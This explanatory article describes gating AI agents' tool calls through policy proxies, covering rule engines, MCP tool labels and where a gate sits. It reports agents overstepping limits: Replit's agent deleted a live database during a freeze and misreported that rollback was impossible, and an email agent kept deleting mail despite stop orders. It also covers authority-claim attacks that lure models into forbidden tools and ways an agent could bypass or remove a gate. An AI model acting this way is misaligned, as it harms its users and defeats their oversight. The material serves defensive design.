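# Context-aware proxies that gate AI agents' access to tools and APIs by time and risk

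## What a context-aware gate is and how it decides on one request

A context-aware gate sits between an AI agent and the services it uses, and lets a request through only if written rules permit it at that moment. The decision depends on who sends the request, what the request would do, and its context, which includes the time of day, how dangerous the caller currently appears, and what happened earlier. The gate can therefore allow a request at 10 a.m. and refuse the same request from the same agent at 10 p.m.

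An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and issues calls to tools and services. The model only writes text, and the software around it turns that text into requests. For example, when the model writes the name of an operation and its arguments in an agreed format (refund order 81734, 450 euros), the software sends a request to a payment service, which issues the refund. Each such request is a tool call. Many agents send tool calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for discovering and calling tools. The program that offers the tools is an MCP server, which may connect to a payment provider, a database or a calendar.

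A service must also identify its caller, so the caller attaches an access token. This is a temporary credential that names a subject (the user, the agent, or a user account made for the agent) and the service that should accept it. A proxy is a server that receives requests for other servers and passes them on. An identity-aware proxy authenticates the caller, or establishes who it is, and then applies the access rules for that identity. If those rules can also depend on the time, a risk level and a record of earlier events, the proxy is a context-aware gate.

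### The running example

A shop sells goods online and runs an operations agent for routine work in its back office. The agent can read orders, pay refunds and change the structure of the order database, for instance by adding a column. The shop has settled on these rules:

| Operation | When risk is not high | When risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Read orders | At any time | At any time |
| Issue a refund of up to 500 euros | Weekdays, 09:00 to 17:00 Berlin time | Never |
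| Change the database structure | Sundays, 02:00 to 04:00 UTC | Never |

The agent may not take any action missing from the table, such as deleting a customer's account. The time limits on refunds follow office hours, while those on database work follow a maintenance window.

### One refund, step by step

On a Tuesday at 10:15 in Berlin a customer reports that a parcel arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund 450 euros. It sends this message:

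```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": "81734", "amount_eur": 450}
  }
}
```

The access token travels beside the message, in a header of the web request. Then the following happens:

1. The message arrives at the gate, which is the only address the agent has for its tools.
2. The gate authenticates the caller. It checks the token's signature, its expiry time and the service it names, and reads off the subject: the shop's operations agent.
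3. The gate reads the tool's name and the arguments out of the message.
4. It gathers context. The clock shows Tuesday, 10:15 in Berlin; the agent's risk level is low; no rule about refunds needs the history.
5. It sends all of this to the policy engine, the component that evaluates the rules.
6. The policy engine returns allow or deny.
7. On allow, the gate forwards the call to the MCP server and hands the result back to the agent. On deny, the MCP server never receives the call and the agent gets a refusal. Either way there is a log entry with the caller, the call, the context and the decision.

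Queries to the policy engine have a fixed structure, which AWS's *Policy Overview* describes for Amazon's agent gateway. The principal, meaning the caller, comes from the token's subject field. The action comes from the tool's name, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context holds the tool's arguments. Other token fields, such as a username or role, are included as tags that a rule can test.

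These inputs are not equally trustworthy. An issuer outside the agent signed the token, and the clock, the risk level and the history come from the gate's side. The tool's name and arguments come from a language model that may just have read a hostile email. This does little harm for the amount, because the rule checks the same number that the payment service will pay. A free-text argument such as "reason for refund" is less reliable, because the model can write anything there. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for this kind of gateway, does not treat the agent's declared intent as evidence of good behaviour, because the model supplies it.

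The gate also cannot determine whether the parcel was broken. If the shop wants a photograph of the damage before it pays, someone has to add that rule to the policy. *Agenra* (2026), a language and checker for agent permissions, states that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement that the policy lacks. It also notes that a tool can fail after a request is authorized. An "allow" in the shop's log therefore does not prove that the customer got the money, so the log needs a separate entry for the outcome.

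### Where the design comes from

The gate descends from the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) proposed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson saw the main threat as a user with legitimate access who writes programs to reach data beyond his clearance. A reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what that user may do.

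Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since tampering would make its checks worthless. The system must invoke it every time, and any program that runs without it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. The report then compared a computer of the day, the HIS 635, with these requirements. The hardware confined each program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, and the operating system, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to test completely.

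An agent is much like the user in Anderson's concept, because it has legitimate access and text it reads while working can make it act against its owner. *Agenra* applies the scheme directly. The monitor must block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them on purpose, and the agent may submit calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. Context makes it harder to meet the requirement that the monitor be small. A gate that depends on a risk score, a store of past events and a table of time zones has more parts that can fail than a gate with a plain list, and the builder must test all of them. The gate also needs authentication, since Anderson's concept assumes that the system has already identified every user.

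Google later applied similar checks across its company network with BeyondCorp, a system that controls employees' access to internal applications and gives no extra trust to requests from inside the office network. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes a component that continuously rates each device and assigns it a trust tier, while every application requires a minimum tier. A laptop missing some noncritical patches drops to an intermediate tier and keeps part of its access. If it lacks a critical patch, it may reach only the services that repair it, and a stolen laptop can be cut off from everything. The shop's rule that a high-risk agent may only read applies the same method to an agent instead of a laptop.

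*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes the access proxy in front of Google's applications. The proxy identifies the user and device, queries a shared engine for the access decision, logs the request, and strips the user's credential before forwarding the request, so that the application cannot replay the credential through the proxy. After a flaw appeared in third-party browser plugins, central control let Google add one high-priority rule that sent outdated browsers to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

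### The gate enforces, the policy engine decides

The standard vocabulary for these parts comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which drew on an older standard for access rules. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) separates a policy enforcement point, which sits on the path of a request and opens or closes it, from a policy decision point. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point. Some implementations merge the engine and the administrator. In the shop, the gate is the enforcement point and holds no rules of its own.

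Google kept its policy engine separate so that the web proxy, the gateway for remote command lines and the network login would all apply rules in the same way. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives another reason, which matters more for agents: rules outside the agent's code are harder to bypass by manipulating the agent. However, the gateway then depends on its connection to the engine. AWS warns that a gateway without permission to query its policy engine denies every tool call by default, even those the rules allow. The agent cannot tell this fault from a strict policy.

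Tool calls need more frequent checks than the NIST model strictly requires. The model, described by Rose and colleagues, grants access per session, after an evaluation that may have happened only "sometime recently". A session opened at 16:50 would then allow the shop's refunds after 17:00. The shop's rules only make sense if its gate evaluates every tool call, as the AWS engine does.

The gate also cannot control what a request does after forwarding it. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the checkpoint and it can apply no further rules to them. Once the gate has forwarded a database command, only the database can restrict what the command touches. Drawing on Google's experience, Cittadini and colleagues recommend putting coarse, company-wide rules at the proxy and fine ones, such as which user may modify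 which record, in the application itself. They found little duplication between the two.

### Rules over attributes

Anderson's report illustrated permissions with a matrix that has a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device. Each cell lists the operations that the user or program may perform on that file or device. The shop's refund rule does not fit into a cell, because the operations agent may use the refund tool on Tuesday morning but not on Tuesday night.

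Attribute-based access control replaces the cell with a condition. In NIST's guide to the method, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as authorization in which a system evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment against policy. In the shop's case, the subject is the operations agent, the object is an order, the operation is a refund of 450 euros, and the time is an attribute of the environment. The risk level can be an attribute of the agent or of the environment; the rule works the same either way. None of this is specific to AI. Rose and colleagues already list the time of a request, previously observed behaviour, deviations from usual patterns and reported active attacks among the factors a policy may include.

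Agents change which part of a request the gate has to read. Google's proxy mostly distinguished requests by host name and web address, and Cittadini and colleagues mention that it would have needed modification to handle cases where the difference lay in the body of the request. With MCP, those cases are normal. The tool's name and the amount are both in the body, so a proxy that reads only the address cannot distinguish a refund from a lookup on the same server. But the body has a known structure. AWS generates the vocabulary for its rules from the gateway's list of tools and validates each rule against it, so a misspelt tool name can be caught before the rule goes live.

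A gate can also use attributes other than amount and time. AgentCap checks where an argument came from. Its policy marks some fields as trusted and free-form text from tools as untrusted, and a value that appears in a tool's output is acceptable if it also appears independently in the trusted part of the task. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, tests whether a value is physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. The shop needs neither check, but if refunds could go to new accounts, it would be sensible to check where a bank account number came from.

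### Default deny, and why a ban wins

With several rules in force, the engine needs a way to combine them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for Cedar, the company's open-source policy language, in which each rule either permits or forbids. If any forbid rule matches the request, the decision is deny. If none does and at least one permit rule matches, the decision is allow. If nothing matches, the decision is deny. For a request r, with P(r) true when at least one permit rule matches and F(r) true when at least one forbid rule matches:

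allow(r) = P(r) ∧ ¬F(r)

The shop can write its policy as one permit rule for each operation in its table and one forbid rule that, when the risk level is high, applies to every call except reads.

| Call | Matching permit rule | Forbid rule matches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 450 euros, Tuesday 10:15 Berlin, low risk | Refunds | No | Allow |
| Refund of 620 euros, same time, low risk | None | No | Deny |
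| Refund of 450 euros, same time, high risk | Refunds | Yes | Deny |
| Read an order, same time, high risk | Reading | No | Allow |
| Change the database, Sunday 03:00 UTC, low risk | Database work | No | Allow |
| Delete a customer's account, any time, low risk | None | No | Deny |

The log should record whether the gate refused a request because no rule permitted it, as with the 620-euro refund, or because a rule forbade it, as with the refund at high risk. If the first refusal was a mistake, the shop needs to widen a permission. If the second was a mistake, someone should check the risk level.

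Under this formula, the order of the rules makes no difference. A new forbid rule can only remove access, so in an emergency the shop can add one without reading the rest of the policy. A new permit rule can only add access, and it can't override a forbid rule. An engine with no rules denies everything, as AWS's *Policy authoring guide* confirms for its own product.

The shop's last rule therefore has to be written as a ban, or as a low-risk condition in the permit rules for refunds and database work. Writing it as "When risk is high, permit reading" would change nothing, because the agent already has permission to read and would keep its permission to issue refunds. Similarly, a rule that forbids refunds unless the risk is low does not itself permit them when the risk is low; a permit rule still has to match.

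BeyondCorp instead applied the first rule that matched, as a traditional firewall does, so an early rule could hide a later one. Cittadini and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but report that Google's security team could reason about such lists fairly easily. Such a list also allows an exception to be placed above a ban. Under Cedar's scheme, usually called deny-overrides, making an exception requires editing the ban itself. That inconvenience seems worth accepting for an agent's gate, because no permission added later in a hurry can cancel the high-risk rule.

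Neither scheme protects against a condition that doesn't match the intention. AWS's example states the requirement as refunds of 500 dollars or less, but its rule tests for an amount below 500, so default deny blocks a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The shop's limit is "up to 500 euros", so its rule needs "less than or equal to".

### The design as a product

*ConfGuard* describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents by 2026. The large cloud providers sell this defence as a service, and AWS's version became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its gateway intercepts the tool calls that agents send through it and evaluates each one in a policy engine. The rules can test the caller, the arguments and the current time. With an extended language called Dogwood, they can also refer to earlier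 events in the same session, or to a score that an outside check computes during the evaluation, such as the likelihood that the text contains a hidden attack. Such a score may not be deterministic, even though the rule that uses it is.

Google's counterpart is Agent Gateway, which enforces its rules through Identity-Aware Proxy. According to Google Cloud's *IAM policies overview*, each agent has its own identity, each service mentioned in a rule must be listed in a registry, and allow and deny policies control agents' access to those services. Conditions can check the tool's name, the MCP operation, and labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, so they can directly enforce "read orders" and "nothing destructive". The listed attributes do not include a call's arguments, so a shop that relied on these conditions alone would have to enforce its 500-euro limit elsewhere, most plausibly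 in the payment service.

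## Choosing which calls to gate, and why an instruction to the agent is not enough

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the rule into its prompt, the text that a model reads before it starts work. The shop could put its refund rule there instead of building a gate. This takes a minute and often works. But the model reads the rule along with everything else, including the customer's email, and if it still produces the wrong call, nothing checks that call before it reaches the payment service.

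### How often models break a written rule

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well such rules work. The experiment used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, each labelled with a domain such as payments or analytics. Its 200 tasks tempted an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. Equal numbers of tasks named the forbidden operation, implied it, led up to it with a harmless first request, or claimed special authority.

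Each model attempted every task under three conditions, with 71 to 182 tools available before filtering. In the first, the model received all the tools and no rule about which to use. In the second, its prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade the others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

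| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written rule helped every model overall, but a model's results without the rule didn't predict how much it would help. Llama did worse than Qwen without the rule and far better with it. On tasks that only implied the forbidden operation, the rule didn't help Qwen, which chose a forbidden tool in 52% of tasks without it and 58% with it. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the rule and 22% with it. In one such task, a supposed CFO demanded an urgent $5,000 refund from an analytics agent, and Haiku picked the refund tool.

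The zeros in the last column follow from the design. A model cannot choose something that is not on its list, so the result would be zero for any model, as long as the labels and the policy are right.

The other figures probably overstate the danger for some agents. The main experiment forced the model to call a tool every time, whereas a real agent can usually decline. A second experiment let the models decline and included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the rule in its prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of them, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The requests differed from those in the main experiment, so the comparison is rough, but Haiku's 11.5% looks high for an agent that is free to refuse. Uppala tested only one prompt template and three models, and notes that better prompts or other models might improve the results. Two of the models are small open ones, and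 the third, Haiku, is Anthropic's smallest.

Even so, a low attack success rate is weak protection against someone who can try again. If each new wording of an attack had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 wordings would succeed is 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%.

The proxy added little delay. Over 1,000 requests for the tool list, its median processing time was 1.5 milliseconds and its 99th percentile was 4.4 milliseconds, compared with half a second to 30 seconds for a model's response. The proxy spent most of its processing time looking up the tools. However, Uppala ran everything on one machine and timed the listing of tools, not the check on each call. A gate that has to fetch a risk score over a network will be slower.

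### Hiding a tool and checking a call

Uppala's proxy filters the tool list and then checks permissions again when a call arrives. Builders sometimes treat filtering as a substitute for the second check. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, allows a server to return only the tools the caller is authorized to use, so filtering is easy to set up, but filtering alone leaves several gaps.

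A model can produce a tool name that was never on its list, by inventing it or copying it from a hostile email. The list can also be out of date, because the specification lets agents store it for a stated time. The specification's example uses five minutes, so a list fetched at 16:58 would still include the shop's refund tool at 17:02. The specification also forbids changing the list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, so a proxy cannot hide a tool because of what the agent just did. Nor can a proxy use the list to treat a refund of 450 euros differently from one of 620, because both use the same tool.

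A proxy that checks calls but leaves forbidden tools visible prevents the harm, but the model can still waste time trying to use those tools. When the permitted tools could not satisfy a request, Qwen made no call in 35% of cases under the prompt rule and in 86% when the proxy hid the forbidden tools.

Hiding tools can also make an agent worse at permitted tasks. On 140 ordinary requests that the agent was allowed to carry out, Qwen's success rate fell from 60.7% with the prompt rule to 48.6% with the shorter tool list, while Llama's rose from 77.9% to 82.1%. The proxy refused none of the permitted calls, so Uppala attributes the differences to the changed set of visible tools. An agent that cannot see the refund tool at 18:00 also has no way to know that refunds resume the next morning. The shop does best to hide the tools its agent is never allowed to use, keep the ones it is sometimes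 allowed to use on the list, and check every call in either case.

### Two incidents without an attacker

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite instructions to wait for human approval. This happened during a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out changes to live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but much of the story comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's explanations. The agent's explanations were unreliable; it told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself.

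A gate could have enforced the freeze with a single rule forbidding every write to the live database until the freeze ended, provided that the agent had no other route to the database and the gate could distinguish live data from test data. Masad wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and Replit's remedies included separating the two automatically. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan, which suggests that the freeze had until then been little more than a request. No gate would have corrected the agent's false statement about the rollback. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

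In the second case, from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent running on her own Mac mini. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so (Willison, 2026). The workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit what the model can read at once. By Yue's account, the instruction was lost during compaction. The agent started deleting mail and kept going despite three messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer to end it.

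Goldman's article reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. Yue attributes the agent's behavior to compaction, but nobody else seems to have confirmed this. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wrote in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she might have missed something.

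A rule enforced at a gate is not part of the conversation, so compaction cannot remove it. Whatever the cause of the attempted deletions, they would have failed if the agent could reach the mail service only through a gate that required approval for each one. Yue could also have used her phone to shut off the agent's access, if the gate had run somewhere other than the Mac mini.

But many gates would have missed these deletions. The screenshots that Willison describes show the agent searching for mail and deleting it with shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A gate that checks only the names of MCP tools would not have caught them. A gate on a general "run a command" tool would have had to interpret the text of each command. Reliable control here requires a check on requests to the mail service itself, or a mail credential that does not permit deletion.

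### What six cyber agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, two American cyber agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) tells organisations to limit an agent's entitlements to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". For the shop, that means specifying the order database, the permitted change and the Sunday window instead of granting general database access.

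The guidance also warns against checking permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker can then exploit a stale "allow". In one of its scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to handle customer support tickets and adds a third-party scheduling component without a proper review. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored permissions for account operations that needed a fresh check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

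The agencies recommend using a risk assessment to decide which operations need more protection, classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want a human to approve actions where an error would do serious damage, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary, because a model that accepts a stranger's claim to be the CFO, as in the experiment above, would probably also accept the claim that no approval is needed.

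The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would arguably keep the shop's agent away from its database structure altogether. They don't say how large a payment or how many records make an action high-impact, so the shop has to set those thresholds itself.

### Sorting the shop's tools

The sorting begins with a list of everything the agent can reach. This list may be longer than the list of MCP tools, as Yue's case shows. It includes any shell the agent can use and any database password in a file it can read.

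Some tools need splitting before anyone can sort them by risk. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool called `execute_sql`, which accepts a database query as text. A query might read a single row or delete a table, so the tool has to count as dangerous. The shop replaces it with separate tools for reading an order, adding a column and removing one, so that the gate can recognise the operation from the tool's name.

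For each operation, the shop then asks whether it can undo the result, how much a single call can affect, and how much harm a mistake would do.

Someone should test whether a call can be undone. Replit had a rollback even though the agent denied it, but the documentation quoted by The Stack says that a rollback discards every change made since the checkpoint. A shop that restores Sunday's database on Monday afternoon would lose Monday's orders. Reach includes people and systems outside the company. The cost of a mistake has to allow for repetition, because an agent that misreads one request may misread a hundred. A hundred wrong refunds of 450 euros come to 45,000 euros, and the limit of 500 euros per refund stops none of them. Capping the total requires a condition that counts earlier payments.

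The answers point to a condition:

- **No condition** suits a call that changes nothing and sends nothing outside the company.
- **A time window** suits a call whose harm depends on the hour. At 11:00 someone in the office may notice a run of strange refunds, and at 03:00 on a Sunday few customers are shopping while the database changes. If the harm is the same at any hour, a window only reduces the time in which it can happen.
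- **A risk condition** suits a call that is routine in normal operation and expensive if an attacker has taken control of the agent.
- **Approval** suits a call that the shop cannot undo, provided such calls are rare enough for a person to read each request properly.

An operation that the agent has no business need for gets no permission at all.

| Operation | Can the shop undo it? | Reach and cost of a mistake | Treatment |
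|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Nothing to undo | One customer's data enters the conversation | No condition |
| Refund up to 500 euros | Only if the customer pays it back | One payment, repeatable | Office hours, risk not high |
| Refund above 500 euros | Only if the customer pays it back | One larger payment | Not permitted; staff handle it |
| Add a column | Yes, by removing it | Every program that uses the database; possible outage | Sunday window, risk not high |
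| Remove a column or table | Only from a backup | Every order in it | Sunday window, risk not high, approval |
| Delete a customer's account | Only from a backup | One customer's records | Not permitted |

The result matches the shop's original rules with one exception. Those rules treated all changes to the database structure alike, but removing a column can destroy data in every order, so the shop now also wants an engineer to approve column removals.

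The read calls in the first row can still contribute to a data leak. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post by the protocol's maintainers, discusses the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data even if every call follows the rules for its tool. Researchers demonstrated this with a calendar server, a tool that runs code and a calendar event containing a malicious description. The shop's agent reads orders, which are private, and may read customers' emails, which are untrusted. The shop can leave reading free of conditions as long as the agent has no tool that sends data out. If the shop adds a tool for sending email, it has to sort its list of calls again.

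### Labels that come with the tools

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can attach annotations to each tool that describe its behaviour, which might make it easier to choose which calls to gate. MCP lists four annotations, each with a default value that software should assume when the annotation is missing.

| Label | What "true" means | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
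| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with parties outside a closed system | True |

These defaults treat an unlabelled tool as if it posed the greatest risk. They matter because many servers don't label their tools, and client software varies in how strictly it applies the defaults.

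The larger problem is that servers label their own tools, and a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. When the protocol's designers discussed the idea, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what use a client could make of a flag it can't trust. They decided to call every label a hint, and the specification requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. If the shop wrote its own database server, it can trust that server's labels about as much as the rest of its own code, but the labels on a stranger's server are unverified.

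Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to external MCP*, a tutorial, shows how easily such claims turn into policy. A script requests the list of tools from the outside MCP server and saves it, labels included, to a file. The next command uploads that file to Google's registry. Later, when an agent calls a tool, the gateway reads the tool's name from the request and looks up its labels in the registry. The lookup works, but the labels came from the server whose tools the gateway is supposed to restrict. Before the upload, the shop should have someone compare the file with what each tool really does and correct it. Even then, the server's operator can change a tool afterwards while the registry keeps the old label.

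The person who writes the rule also chooses what a missing label means. The tutorial's conditions take this form:

```text
api.getAttribute('iap.googleapis.com/ATTRIBUTE_NAME', 'DEFAULT_VALUE') == 'DESIRED_VALUE'
```

The second item in the brackets is the value that the gateway uses when it finds no label. Suppose a server offers a tool that deletes orders and has no labels at all:

| Permit rule | Missing label counts as | Unlabelled deletion tool |
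|---|---|---|
| Allow if read-only is true | False | Denied |
| Allow if read-only is true | True | Allowed |
| Allow if destructive is false | True | Denied |
| Allow if destructive is false | False | Allowed |

"False" is therefore the safe default for the read-only label and the dangerous one for the destructive label. A builder who habitually types "false" for every missing value will eventually write the last row, and won't notice the mistake until an unlabelled tool appears. The safe default can also block the messages an agent must send to open a connection to the server and request the tool list before its first call, because those messages name no tool and so have no labels. This is why the tutorial's rule, which permits one tool by name, also accepts an empty name.

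Even an accurate label can mislead, because "destructive" has more than one meaning. The documentation for one of the Model Context Protocol's software kits contrasts destructive updates with purely additive ones. Google's tutorial uses the word for changes that may be irreversible or lose data. A refund adds a payment to the books and deletes nothing, so a payment server could accurately label it not destructive under the first definition, even though the shop can't take the money back. None of the four labels covers the amount at stake either.

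The labels are still useful if they can only remove access. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* recommends permitting specific tools by name and adding deny rules for cases such as destructive tools on live systems. Deny rules override permissions there, as they do in Cedar. If the shop permits tools by name from its own table and uses labels only in deny rules, a false label cannot grant access to anything. If the payment provider's server labels its refund tool harmless, the shop's limits on amount, hours and risk still apply. Deny rules, too, should treat a missing destructive label as true.

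## Placing the gate so that every call passes through it

The shop's conditions apply only to calls that reach the gate. Anderson required a system to invoke its reference monitor every time, which is hard to ensure with an agent because it can often reach the same service by several routes. The builder also has to choose where on a route to place the gate. For the 450-euro refund, the gate could be in the agent's own process, at the point where the call leaves the agent's machine for the network, at the MCP server or at the payment service. The shop can also check earlier, when the agent requests the access token it needs for the call.

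| Position | What it can read | What it misses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the agent's process | Tool name, arguments, target address | What a permitted script does once it runs | Anyone who can edit the agent's code, possibly including the agent |
| Outbound gateway for all traffic | Host; path and message body only if it decrypts the traffic | Actions on the agent's own machine | Whoever controls the agent's deployment or network settings |
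| Gateway for MCP tools only | Tool name, arguments | Shell commands and direct web requests | Whoever edits the agent's list of tool servers |
| Reverse proxy in front of one service | Host, path, and arguments if it parses the body | Calls to every other service | The service's operator |
| Token issuer | The caller and the service it wants to use | Path, tool name, arguments | The identity administrators |

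Much of the second column is due to encryption. Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A filter that doesn't decrypt this traffic can usually read the host name, but not the path or the message body. It could block the whole payment service but not enforce a limit of 500 euros.

### A check inside the agent's process

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) describes a system that works from inside the agent. The developer adds a client to the agent's code, and a server holds the rules and can serve many agents on different machines. Before a tool runs, the client sends the call and its context to the server. The server returns a decision, and the client allows or blocks the call.

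The server can check a call in three ways. It can apply written rules that test the agent's identity, the tool, its arguments, the target address and the session history, so a rule can cover a sequence of calls as well as a single one. It can also use a language model to judge the call. Luo and colleagues criticise earlier systems for giving the judging model the same prompt in every situation. The third option is to send the call to a person for review.

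The reported results are mostly about convenience. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code, with ready-made adapters for several common agent frameworks. A table compares AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems. The paper describes a working design but gives no figures for attacks stopped, legitimate calls refused or delay. WhitzardAgent's *Overview*, the project's documentation, warns that the software is still under development and may contain bugs.

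Because the client runs in the agent's process, it can check actions that never cross the network, such as deleting a file on the agent's own disk, which no gateway can stop. The documentation recommends AgentGuard for agents that run shell commands, write files or use databases. A check in the process could also have inspected the shell commands that Summer Yue's agent used to delete her mail.

The weakness is that a client inside the agent enforces the decisions the server makes outside it. Suppose the agent writes a script that sends ten refunds, and then asks to run it. The client checks the command that starts the script, but the script's own requests go straight to the payment service unless someone has also put them under control. The process on the agent's side also supplies the identity, role and trust level that the rules test, so an attacker who controls it could try to send false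 ones.

Luo and colleagues call AgentGuard "mandatory" access control, meaning that a program cannot opt out of the rules. This is true only as long as nobody can remove the ten lines. An agent with permission to edit its own source files might be able to remove them, which would violate Anderson's requirement that the monitor be tamper-proof.

### An outbound gateway for all traffic

Google's Agent Gateway moves enforcement out of the agent and onto the network. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* announced that customers can route all agent traffic on Google Cloud through it. However, this routing is a setting that someone has to turn on.

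Google Cloud's *Route Agent Runtime traffic through Agent Gateway* has the operator name a gateway in the agent's deployment settings. Agent Runtime, the hosting service, then sends the agent's outbound requests to that gateway, which decrypts them by standing in for the server the agent is calling, such as a payment provider. The agent would normally reject such a connection, but it accepts this one because its software trusts the gateway's certificate authority. Google installs the necessary certificate when it builds the agent from source code, but customers who supply a finished software image have to install it themselves.

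Identity-Aware Proxy then evaluates the rules, and on a denial the agent receives an error with the web status code 403.

How much a rule can test depends on whether the destination is in Agent Registry, Google's catalogue of approved agents, tool servers and other addresses. Google Cloud lists these attributes, among others:

| Destination | What a rule can test |
|---|---|
| Registered MCP server | The server, the MCP method, the tool's name and its labels |
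| Registered web address of another kind | The name of its registry entry |
| Unregistered address | Host, path and HTTP method (such as GET or POST) |

For an MCP call, the gateway parses the JSON message in the request body and extracts the tool's name. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway accepts all HTTP-based traffic but parses request data this way only for MCP. If the payment provider offers an ordinary web API alongside its MCP server and the shop has registered that API, a rule on the listed attributes can allow or block the whole API but cannot distinguish a refund from a lookup.

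The gateway blocks unregistered destinations by default, but an administrator can permit them. Google's own MCP servers and agents on Agent Runtime enter the registry automatically, according to another Google tutorial. Customers have to register their own MCP servers and any Google web APIs that the agent uses.

This default can stop an agent from working. The gateway matches host names exactly and does not accept wildcards, but a single Google service can have several host names, and different software versions use different ones. Google Cloud also warns that deployment itself can fail if the gateway doesn't permit access to the agent's language model.

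A developer who can change the deployment settings can name a different gateway or none, unless the company forbids it. Google Cloud lets an administrator write an organisation-wide constraint that rejects any agent without a gateway from an approved list. The published example applies when someone creates or updates an agent, so an agent already running without a gateway would presumably continue until its next update. Agents deployed on Agent Runtime before 29 April 2026 cannot use the gateway until the shop redeploys them.

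Other outbound filters cover less. GitHub's Copilot coding agent runs behind a firewall with a list of permitted hosts. According to GitHub's *Customize the firewall*, this firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, not to MCP servers or to programs that run during setup. The firewall can also be disabled entirely in the repository settings, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* documents a separate filter with rules for paths as well as domains, but the path rules require the filter to decrypt the traffic.

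### Gates in front of the tools

A gateway for MCP tools is the easiest place to enforce the shop's refund rule, because every message it receives has a known structure. In Uppala's proxy, each agent presents a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file lists the kinds of tool each role may use. The builder does not have to change the model or the client software. AWS's gateway can also check the arguments of a call, including the refund amount.

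Such a gateway controls only the calls that agents send to it. An agent with a shell can bypass the MCP gateway by sending a request straight to the payment provider's web API. Someone who edits the agent's configuration can also replace the gateway's address with that of the tool server behind it, so the tool server should accept connections only from the gateway.

A reverse proxy sits in front of one service and receives every request to it, however the agent is set up. It therefore also covers an agent that an employee has installed without telling anyone. But it doesn't receive calls to other services, so a proxy in front of the order system has no record that the agent read a suspicious email a minute ago unless another component supplies one.

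The shop can put a reverse proxy in front of its own order system, but not in front of the payment provider, whose API is open to customers over the internet. For that API, the shop controls only who holds its credentials and any limits the provider lets it set.

### The token issuer

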